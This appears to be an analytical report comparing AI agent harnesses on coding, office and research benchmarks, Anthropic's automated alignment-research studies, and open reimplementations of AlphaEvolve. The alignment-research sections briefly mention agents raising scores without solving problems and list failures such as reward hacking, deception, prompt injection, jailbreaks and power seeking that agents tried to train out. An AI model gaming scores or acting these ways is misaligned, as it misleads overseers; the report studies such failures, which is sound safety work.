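*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own harnesses with deepagents, an independent harness that works with models from many companies. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in deepagents and in Anthropic's agent development kit, which uses Claude Code's loop. GPT-5.5 ran in deepagents and in OpenAI's equivalent kit for Codex. The tasks were private or newer than the models' training data, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 80 tasks twice, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt.

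| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The differences are tiny, but both intervals include an advantage of almost seven points for the native harness, so Arjmandi warns that the results don't establish that the harnesses are equivalent. If deepagents solved half of a set of tasks, a native harness with a seven-point advantage would solve 57%. By a rough calculation from the width of the Opus interval, a test would need about 250 similar tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

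The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. On 61 tasks from the company's own code repositories, the native harness solved 37.7% and deepagents 46.7%. On 19 programming-contest problems, the native harness solved 84.2% and deepagents 60.5%. At the same solve rates, the native harness would lead by about seven points instead of trailing by one if the set were split equally between the two types.

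Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. Still, randomly relabelling the tasks produced a contrast this strong only 0.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. It solved every contest problem in both harnesses, and its scores on repository tasks differed by less than two points. The task set deliberately includes many tasks on which the two native agents had disagreed in an earlier run, so its averages may not apply to ordinary programming work.

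The native harnesses had a clearer advantage in speed. The median completed run took 392 seconds in Anthropic's kit, compared with 596 in deepagents, and 280 seconds in OpenAI's kit, compared with 420 in deepagents. With Opus, deepagents made about twice as many tool calls as the native harness and reached the time limit in 32 of 160 attempts, while the native harness reached it in one. Eleven of those 32 had already produced a correct solution.

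At list prices, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and about 1.2 times as much as Codex with GPT-5.5. The OpenAI figures were within 4% of the amount charged to the account. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs left no record of their token use. Depending on which harness used those tokens, deepagents could have cost anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Claude Code. The cost advantage is therefore reasonably well supported for Codex but uncertain for Claude Code.

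### A larger test on bug fixing

*What Does a Harness Buy?* ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1%, mini-swe-agent 93.1% and OpenCode 93.4%. The 90% intervals for Claude Code's lead run from roughly zero to four points, so a seven-point advantage looks unlikely on these tasks.

The independent harnesses failed on fewer than 7% of the tasks, however, which left little room for a large lead. A two-percentage-point gain would remove more than a quarter of those failures. The 45 hardest tasks left more room, but Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of them in each of three runs, while mini-swe-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38.

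The same experiment tested more directly how closely Claude depends on the details of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks with the standard version. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or using a year-old release changed the result by no more than one task. A model that had learned to rely on one exact set of tools should have done worse. A test with so few tasks could easily miss a moderate effect, but the results make a very tight dependence on the harness implausible for bug fixing.

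### Tests in which Claude Code does better

Claude Code's clearest win is outside programming. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 67 office tasks, such as reviewing contracts and preparing production reports, with documents in several languages. Agents received partial credit for each requirement they met, up to a score of 1. The table gives the best of three runs for four of the models.

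| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.853 |

Opus 4.8 scored 0.225 higher in Claude Code than in Codex. GLM-5.2 had its best score in Codex, so the gap seems to come from pairing Claude with Codex rather than from a general weakness in Codex. Opus 4.8's lead in Claude Code over Hermes, its best independent harness, was about half as large. Opus 4.7 did no better in Claude Code than in Hermes, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better in Hermes and Claude Code than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

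Joint training could explain these results only if its benefit varied widely between companies and even between successive Claude models. That is possible, but Li and colleagues changed whole harnesses at once, so they can't identify the cause. They label the figures in the table "Pass@1", but the figures are the best of three runs, which is higher than an agent's typical result in a single attempt.

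CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published papers, once seemed to offer much stronger evidence. *CORE-Bench is solved* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code and 42% in CORE-Agent, the Princeton team's harness. Claude Code also cost about half as much, at $87. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for CORE-Agent. After the team corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, Claude Code's score rose to 95%.

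The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 also gained 18 points from the switch, and the older Opus 4.1 lost almost 10, which fits that explanation. But Sonnet 4, also an older model, gained 14. The team also hypothesized that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had begun to hinder stronger ones.

Most of the gap disappeared when Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark and replaced some of its tasks. Opus 4.5 then scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks out of 39. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent scored higher. The original near-doubling is therefore weak evidence about the effect of joint training, because much of it depended on which tasks the benchmark included and how it graded them.

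The comparison with OpenCode on the corrected benchmark is more favourable to native harnesses. Opus 4.5 solved three more tasks in Claude Code than in OpenCode, and GPT-5.4 solved five more in Codex. Opus 4.6 solved four more in Claude Code, although it could use extended reasoning only there. In many of OpenCode's failures, software wouldn't install or repeated repairs used up the time limit. Better handling of installation problems could close part of this gap without training the model.

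Native harnesses also score higher on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, while Claude 5 Fable scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. The leaderboard lists each score with a margin of about two points either way. Terminus 2 is also a fairly weak baseline, since it scored well below Terminus-KIRA on an earlier version of the benchmark.

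### Better than the average harness, or better than the best?

Whether native harnesses have an advantage depends partly on which independent harnesses they are compared with. *Finding the Right Fit* compares them with the best of four independent harnesses on each test. TUA-Bench covers general terminal work, ALE-CLI covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4 covers hard command-line problems. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the averages are calculated from the study's results.

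| Test | Native harness | Average of four independent harnesses | Best independent harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code* | | | |
| TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) |
| ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 (OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 (OpenHands) |
| *GPT-6 Astra in Codex* | | | |
| TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |
| ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 (Pi) |
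| Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 (Pi) |

GPT-6 Astra never got its best score with Codex, while Opus 5 got its best score with Claude Code on two of the three tests. The best of four harnesses is a demanding standard, though, because each task was run only once and the top score probably owes something to luck. Users also don't know in advance which harness will score best. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the average independent harness on every test, while Codex scored about the same as that average.

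Claude Code is a sensible default for a research group that uses Claude and can't test several harnesses. A poor choice can hurt performance. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 solved only 30% of the tasks in Pi, the harness in which GPT-6 Astra did best. Pi's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the rest of a run. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands there, which made it well suited to a minimal harness built by someone else.

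Making both the model and the harness doesn't guarantee an advantage. One of the four independent harnesses in the study comes from DeepSeek, which also makes DeepSeek V4 Pro. On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, that model had its lowest score in DeepSeek's harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, it had its highest score there, but it solved only 6 of 63 tasks, one more than in the next-best harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found that, with one of DeepSeek's smaller models, the company's harness did about as well as the three from other makers.

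### Native harnesses on an AI research task

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what AI developers do. An agent receives a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions well, and must improve the model's score on a given benchmark. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, and receives no training data or starter code. It must find or create the data, write the training program, run experiments and submit a trained model. The full test combines four small base models with seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine.

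| Agent's model | Native harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 (Codex) | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 (Gemini CLI) | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 (Claude Code) | 17.3 |

The untrained models average 7.5 on this scale, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved them in OpenCode. On one coding benchmark, the models it submitted scored 5.8, lower than the 12.8 they started with. The native scores are averages of three complete runs, but each OpenCode score comes from a single run. In Codex, the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 12.

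This result best fits the joint-training argument, since OpenAI made GPT-5.1 Codex Max for use in Codex. But Rank and colleagues didn't establish why the model failed in OpenCode, and a faulty connection between the model and OpenCode could have had the same effect. Gemini's gap is small enough to be mostly noise. Claude scored about the same in both harnesses, but cost roughly $420 per run in Claude Code and $250 in OpenCode. Rank and colleagues write that native harnesses "consistently outperform OpenCode", which is too strong a claim to base on three models, one of which showed little difference.

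OpenCode also wasn't a general obstacle to this kind of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.6 in it over three runs, second only to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 23.2. Reaching these scores doesn't take much scientific insight. Adding a few worked examples to the untrained models' prompts raised their average to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30 mainly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly. At this level, a harness could matter mostly by helping the agent finish a working training program in time.

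Agents have since reached that level. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results on the same benchmark separately for each base model. On Qwen3-4B, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.8 in Claude Code, while Kimi K3 scored 30.3 and GLM-5.2 scored 29.9 in the same harness. On SmolLM3-3B, Opus 4.8 led them by 6 to 8 points. These results can't show whether Opus would have done worse in another harness, but they show that Claude Code can be useful for research when it runs models that Anthropic didn't train.

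### What short autonomous tests can miss

People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the agent's work and redirecting it, but nearly all of these tests leave the agent alone until it finishes. METR's researcher saw that GPT-5's runs in Codex often ended with an offer to do more, such as committing the changes to the project's history. A real user could have accepted the offer, but nobody was there to reply during the test.

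Testers also switch off or leave out features that might help in longer work. Arjmandi disabled the native harnesses' systems for approving actions, and *Finding the Right Fit* added no memory, skills or external services beyond each harness's defaults. These choices make a comparison fairer, but they exclude any advantage that builds up over weeks on the same project. An agent that can remember why last month's training run failed gets no benefit from that memory in a test that starts every task from scratch.

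A harness's speed matters more when someone is waiting for each result. In Arjmandi's experiment, a person who ran ten typical Opus tasks one after another would have waited about 34 minutes longer with deepagents than with the native harness and gotten roughly the same number of correct solutions. Someone running four agents at once would lose less time, because other results would arrive in the meantime.

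Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study with people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without Codex running GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long. The agent needed no help after the initial set-up in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, so tests of the agent working alone may be a fair guide to its performance on tasks this clearly specified. But the study compared Codex with no AI. To test whether Codex gets more from GPT-5.4 than an independent harness does, some participants would have to use the same model in a harness such as Pi.

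### Why a native harness is only a partial stand-in for an internal one

Even if a developer's models worked much better in its own harness, that alone wouldn't put its staff ahead of its customers, because customers can buy the same model and harness. The difference would mainly hurt people who build or prefer independent harnesses. Training models to use a particular harness or set of tools would favour the developer's staff only if the developer didn't release that harness or those tools.

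Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company could deliberately make its harness depend on tools available only inside AI labs, so that a stolen copy would be of little use. A model trained with such tools could be much more productive inside the company than in Claude Code or Codex. Tests of public products could not detect this difference, so they would underestimate the advantage of the company's staff no matter how many tasks they included.

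The results for public harnesses are still relevant, because Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to make Claude Code and Codex work well with their own models. Yet on ordinary programming tasks, these products have at most a modest lead over good independent harnesses. A slightly newer internal build is unlikely to do far better on the same kind of work, especially since running Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code made so little difference. A large internal advantage would more plausibly come from something the public product lacks, such as the company's own experiment records or a model trained to use them.

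## What happens when a developer's research harness is published or rebuilt outside?

Anthropic has published the code of two research harnesses, and outside programmers have built open versions of a third, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The open versions match AlphaEvolve on some mathematical problems and fall well short on others, though often on small budgets. Anthropic's harnesses did well with models that anyone can use, but no outside group seems to have published a run of either. In both cases, how people set up the problem appears to matter at least as much as the software that searches for solutions.

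### Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which a team of Claude-based automated alignment researchers (AARs) worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem is a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

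In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chat replies was better, and a larger model learned from those judgements. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to an *S* of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

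In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel, each in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace for running experiments. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code through a common store, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. They worked a combined 800 hours over five days, cost about $18,000, and reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

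The comparison favours the agents in several ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents worked about seven times as long. The agents could also invent methods, whereas the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from methods that happened to suit this test set. Agents also sometimes raise a score without solving the problem, which is another reason to test their methods on data not used in the search.

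Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was about half the original score but still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

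The most demanding test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. One of the agents' methods improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so there were stronger methods they didn't try in production. They also suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too simple. The result is therefore weak evidence against the agents' ideas in general. Still, the production test matters most to an AI developer, and it is the only one that outsiders couldn't have run.

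### Lessons from building the agents

One comparison used two teams of nine agents, all running the same model. In one team, each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples. The other team received no directions, and its agents soon settled on similar ideas. The undirected team reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline, while the directed team reached 0.97. With one team in each condition, chance could explain some of the difference.

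Wen and colleagues draw their other lessons from development runs and call them preliminary, because they saw the patterns repeatedly but did not test them at full scale. Agents did worse with a fixed workflow that took them from idea to plan to code to full training. Without one, they tended to run a quick, small-scale experiment first and commit to full training only if the idea's main assumption held. This fits the general trend towards simpler harnesses as models improve. Generating a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

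Agents also made better use of one another's findings when the harness copied every finding into each sandbox. Local copies let an agent browse and come across useful results by accident, whereas with keyword search or a remote search tool it found only what it already knew to look for.

A competent group could vary its starting prompts and abandon a fixed workflow without seeing Anthropic's code, so publishing these lessons may have given outsiders much of the harness's value.

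### The second harness, step by step

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a more structured harness to a wider set of problems. In each run, agents tried to reduce one alignment failure, such as deception, in a small open-weight model. They used *post-training*, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

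A run begins with a literature survey. Four agents search for earlier work and write a short guide to each method, including the settings needed to reproduce it. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's attempts so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods.

Before training anything, the agent writes a short paper on its chosen method, covering the reasoning, the training data and the settings. The harness then locks the paper so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning after seeing the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a more capable model. A further check compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way.

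Training with an approved method runs for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre processor. A separate evaluator then scores the trained model on test data that the agents can't open, and the result goes to the shared forum. The agent starts its next attempt with an empty context window and a memory file listing what it has tried. The run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if scores stop improving.

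This is a fixed sequence of steps, a kind of structure that held agents back in the April study. But the steps leave the choice of method open, and some exist mainly to help human readers. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues did not compare their harness with a looser one, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the added structure hurt the agents' results.

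### Results on ten alignment failures

For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Each score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

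The table gives the best result that Chen and colleagues report for each failure.

| Alignment failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
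| Social bias | Letting demographic groups shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

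The agents had optimised for these benchmarks, so the results on one additional benchmark per failure, which the agents never saw, are better evidence. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks. Selected methods also kept their benefit in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Scoring on several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third.

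The check for side effects was loose. It disqualified a method only if a general ability score fell by clearly more than the margin of error, in practice about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but drops of that size could matter to users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously titled version of the study, accordingly says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

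Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The proposals covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours to write a proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could test an idea, learn from the result and try again.

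The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the highest of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

Anthropic's headline comparison makes the gap look larger still. On deception, it compares the agents' 85%, the average of the best results from several runs, with 20%, the average for six human proposals. Anthropic also states that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal above 60%. The comparison with the best proposal is more useful, because a research group normally develops its best idea and drops the others.

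In a further test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents' advantage over people came mainly from repeated testing and less from better initial ideas. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine those methods.

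### Which parts of the harness mattered

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the harness and reran the search on sycophancy to see which parts helped. The table shows the share of the gap each version had closed after 150 scored methods.

| Version of the harness | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
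| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about 6 points. Removing the literature review lowered it by nearly 9, in a comparison where neither version had internet access. Removing internet access caused no detectable drop.

These results are only suggestive, because each version ran once. The version without internet access scored 6 points higher than the complete harness, a difference about as large as the forum's apparent benefit. Web search is unlikely to have lowered the score that much, so much of the variation is probably chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same version, the results differed by more than the gaps in the table.

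The April and August studies also had different results on varied starting points. In August, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams on jailbreaks with a different human idea for each agent, seven with one shared idea, and seven with none. The varied ideas made the search broader at first, but the agents converged within about 20 methods, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. The August test was better replicated than the April one, but the problem, the model and the harness had all changed, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong.

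Restricting the training methods had a much larger effect than removing any part of the harness. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, their best sycophancy result fell from 26.4% to 4.5%. Allowing one more technique, in which a copy of the model acts as its teacher, raised it to 18.7%. The 4.5% run proposed more methods than any other, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain its low score. These were also single runs, but the differences are several times larger than those from removing parts of the harness. A group that copied the harness could therefore still get poor results if it gave its agents too few training methods to choose from.

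### What Anthropic released and what it kept

In April, Anthropic released the sandbox environment, datasets and baseline methods. In August, it released the harness and benchmarks. The main experiments used Opus 4.8, which customers can buy access to, and small open-weight models, which the agents trained.

A university group could probably also afford the whole experiment. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 hours on one processor. The literature survey, code checks and evaluations would cost extra.

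An outside run would directly test how well the harness works without Anthropic's staff, but none seems to have appeared so far. *Athanor* (2026), which cites the August study, describes a separately built system that lets agents carry out post-training research from start to finish. It shows that others are working on the same idea, but it does not replicate the August study.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment closest to Anthropic's own work because they don't have access to its unfinished models. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised for the same automated audit that produced these scores,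 and the audit scores cover only ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's usual training. Only a developer with access to its own unfinished models can investigate that question.

Larger experiments are possible outside the developer but expensive. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, each with eight H100 processors. That comes to as much as 16,000 processor-hours, over 200 times the training time in a typical small run.

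The released software may not be what Anthropic's staff use every day. Both studies came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program, whose projects use open-weight models. The studies show that a harness can do well on problems with a clear score, and that Anthropic was willing to publish it. They don't show whether Anthropic's unpublished tools are better, or by how much.

### How AlphaEvolve works

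Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 without publishing the code. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. According to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), the user supplies a description of the problem, a program that scores solutions, and a working but usually poor first solution.

AlphaEvolve can search for a program that fits 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, and makes the sum of their radii as large as possible. The first program might place the circles in two simple rings. AlphaEvolve puts this program in a prompt that instructs Google's Gemini models to change it. Gemini Flash, a fast model, produces many variations, while the stronger Gemini Pro contributes fewer but better suggestions. An evaluator runs each new program, checks that the circles fit, and adds up the radii.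 AlphaEvolve stores the programs with their scores and selects some of the better ones as starting points for the next round.

This works only when a computer can score the answer. Selecting on the score alone can also waste information, and Wen and colleagues argue against this kind of search for research agents. If a good training method fails because of one bad setting, an evolutionary search may abandon it, whereas an agent that reads the training log could fix the setting and try again.

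Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Inside Google, a scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken up only about 5% of training time. Training is so expensive that the saving is still valuable, but a smaller organisation would gain much less from the same discovery.

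### Open versions on the circle problem

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems of this kind that appeared after AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve directly reimplements AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, uses a similar search and aims to need fewer attempts (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025).

The circle problem has become a common test for these systems. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) list scores for several of the systems, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) adds the number of rounds in OpenEvolve's original run. Two other papers report reruns of OpenEvolve with newer models.

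| System | Models | Rounds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first version | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | Not reported | 2.63586 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | Not reported | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 460 | 2.63429 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1 | 200 | 2.6307 |
| OpenEvolve | Claude Sonnet 5 | 111 | 2.63598 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Claude Sonnet 4 and three small OpenAI models | 150 | 2.63598 |
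| ThetaEvolve | An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters | Not reported | 2.63598 |

Outsiders have caught up on this problem. OpenEvolve's original score was within 0.1% of AlphaEvolve's, and ThetaEvolve reached the best known value with a very small model. But the table can't be used to rank the harnesses, because the models and the number of rounds differ. Later systems also had an easier task, since their builders knew what score was possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes the best known result and suggestions for reaching it. Models trained after May 2025 may also have had published solutions in their training data.

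The three OpenEvolve runs show that a result can depend heavily on when the run stops. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), OpenEvolve with Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.6298 after 100 rounds, below its original result with much older models. Eleven rounds later, it reached the best known value. Anyone who stopped the run at 100 rounds would have concluded that OpenEvolve had failed.

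Comparisons that use the same model are more informative. *optimize_anything* (2026) reports that its system of the same name reached 2.63598 with GPT-5.1 after 63 attempts, at a cost of $3.18. OpenEvolve reached 2.6307 with the same model after 200 rounds, at a cost of $6.85. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own open system beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. That system also equalled or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. In both papers, the people who ran the comparison had built the winning system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals.

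### Simple alternatives and the importance of the set-up

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether such elaborate searches are necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best. The second worked in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of the previous round's working programs. Neither used scores to choose which programs to build on.

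Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Programs in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
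| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Working in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. The comparison is imperfect because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem and divided its work between Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper models, while the simple methods used only Pro. But Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern, so they had little reason to make the company's own system look weak.

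AlphaEvolve remained ahead of all three methods on five of the nine problems. The gap was largest for the kissing number, the most equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the others found at most 438. AlphaEvolve's harness may be better at such problems, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger, and Google DeepMind gave it more expert knowledge.

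Outsiders can go further when they use more than a simple search. TTT-Discover, the system behind *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, started from scratch and found a bound of 1.50286 for the first autocorrelation inequality, lower than AlphaEvolve's. ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's published solution and ended with a very similar one. A developer that publishes its results therefore gives rivals a better starting point, even if it keeps the harness closed.

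Small differences in the set-up can also make one harness look better than another. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave little more than the problem. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but a comparison that gives such hints to only one system is unfair.

Reformulating the problem had a larger effect than any choice of search method. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound in an "uncertainty inequality". AlphaEvolve had lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched that result. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 on the same budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as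 the original one. As with the training methods in Anthropic's sycophancy experiment, the limits people placed on the search mattered more than the details of the harness.

The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Working in rounds beat AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle machine-learning competitions, on six of the ten competitions tested. Gideoni and colleagues also tested systems that search automatically for a better harness for answering mathematics questions. The search tended to choose harnesses that had been lucky on a small test set, and their accuracy fell by more than 10 points on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer did better. An AI developer that tunes its internal harness automatically could make the same mistake, although it has the resources to run the repeated tests that would reveal it.

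These experiments cost tens of dollars each, but Gideoni and colleagues doubt that a larger budget would make a more elaborate search worthwhile. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

If the set-up matters this much, the people who write it matter too. Google DeepMind reports that it could prepare most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and discovering constraints they had not thought to specify. A harness can't supply that knowledge, so a company whose experts have already done this work on its own problems would keep an advantage even if others copied its code.

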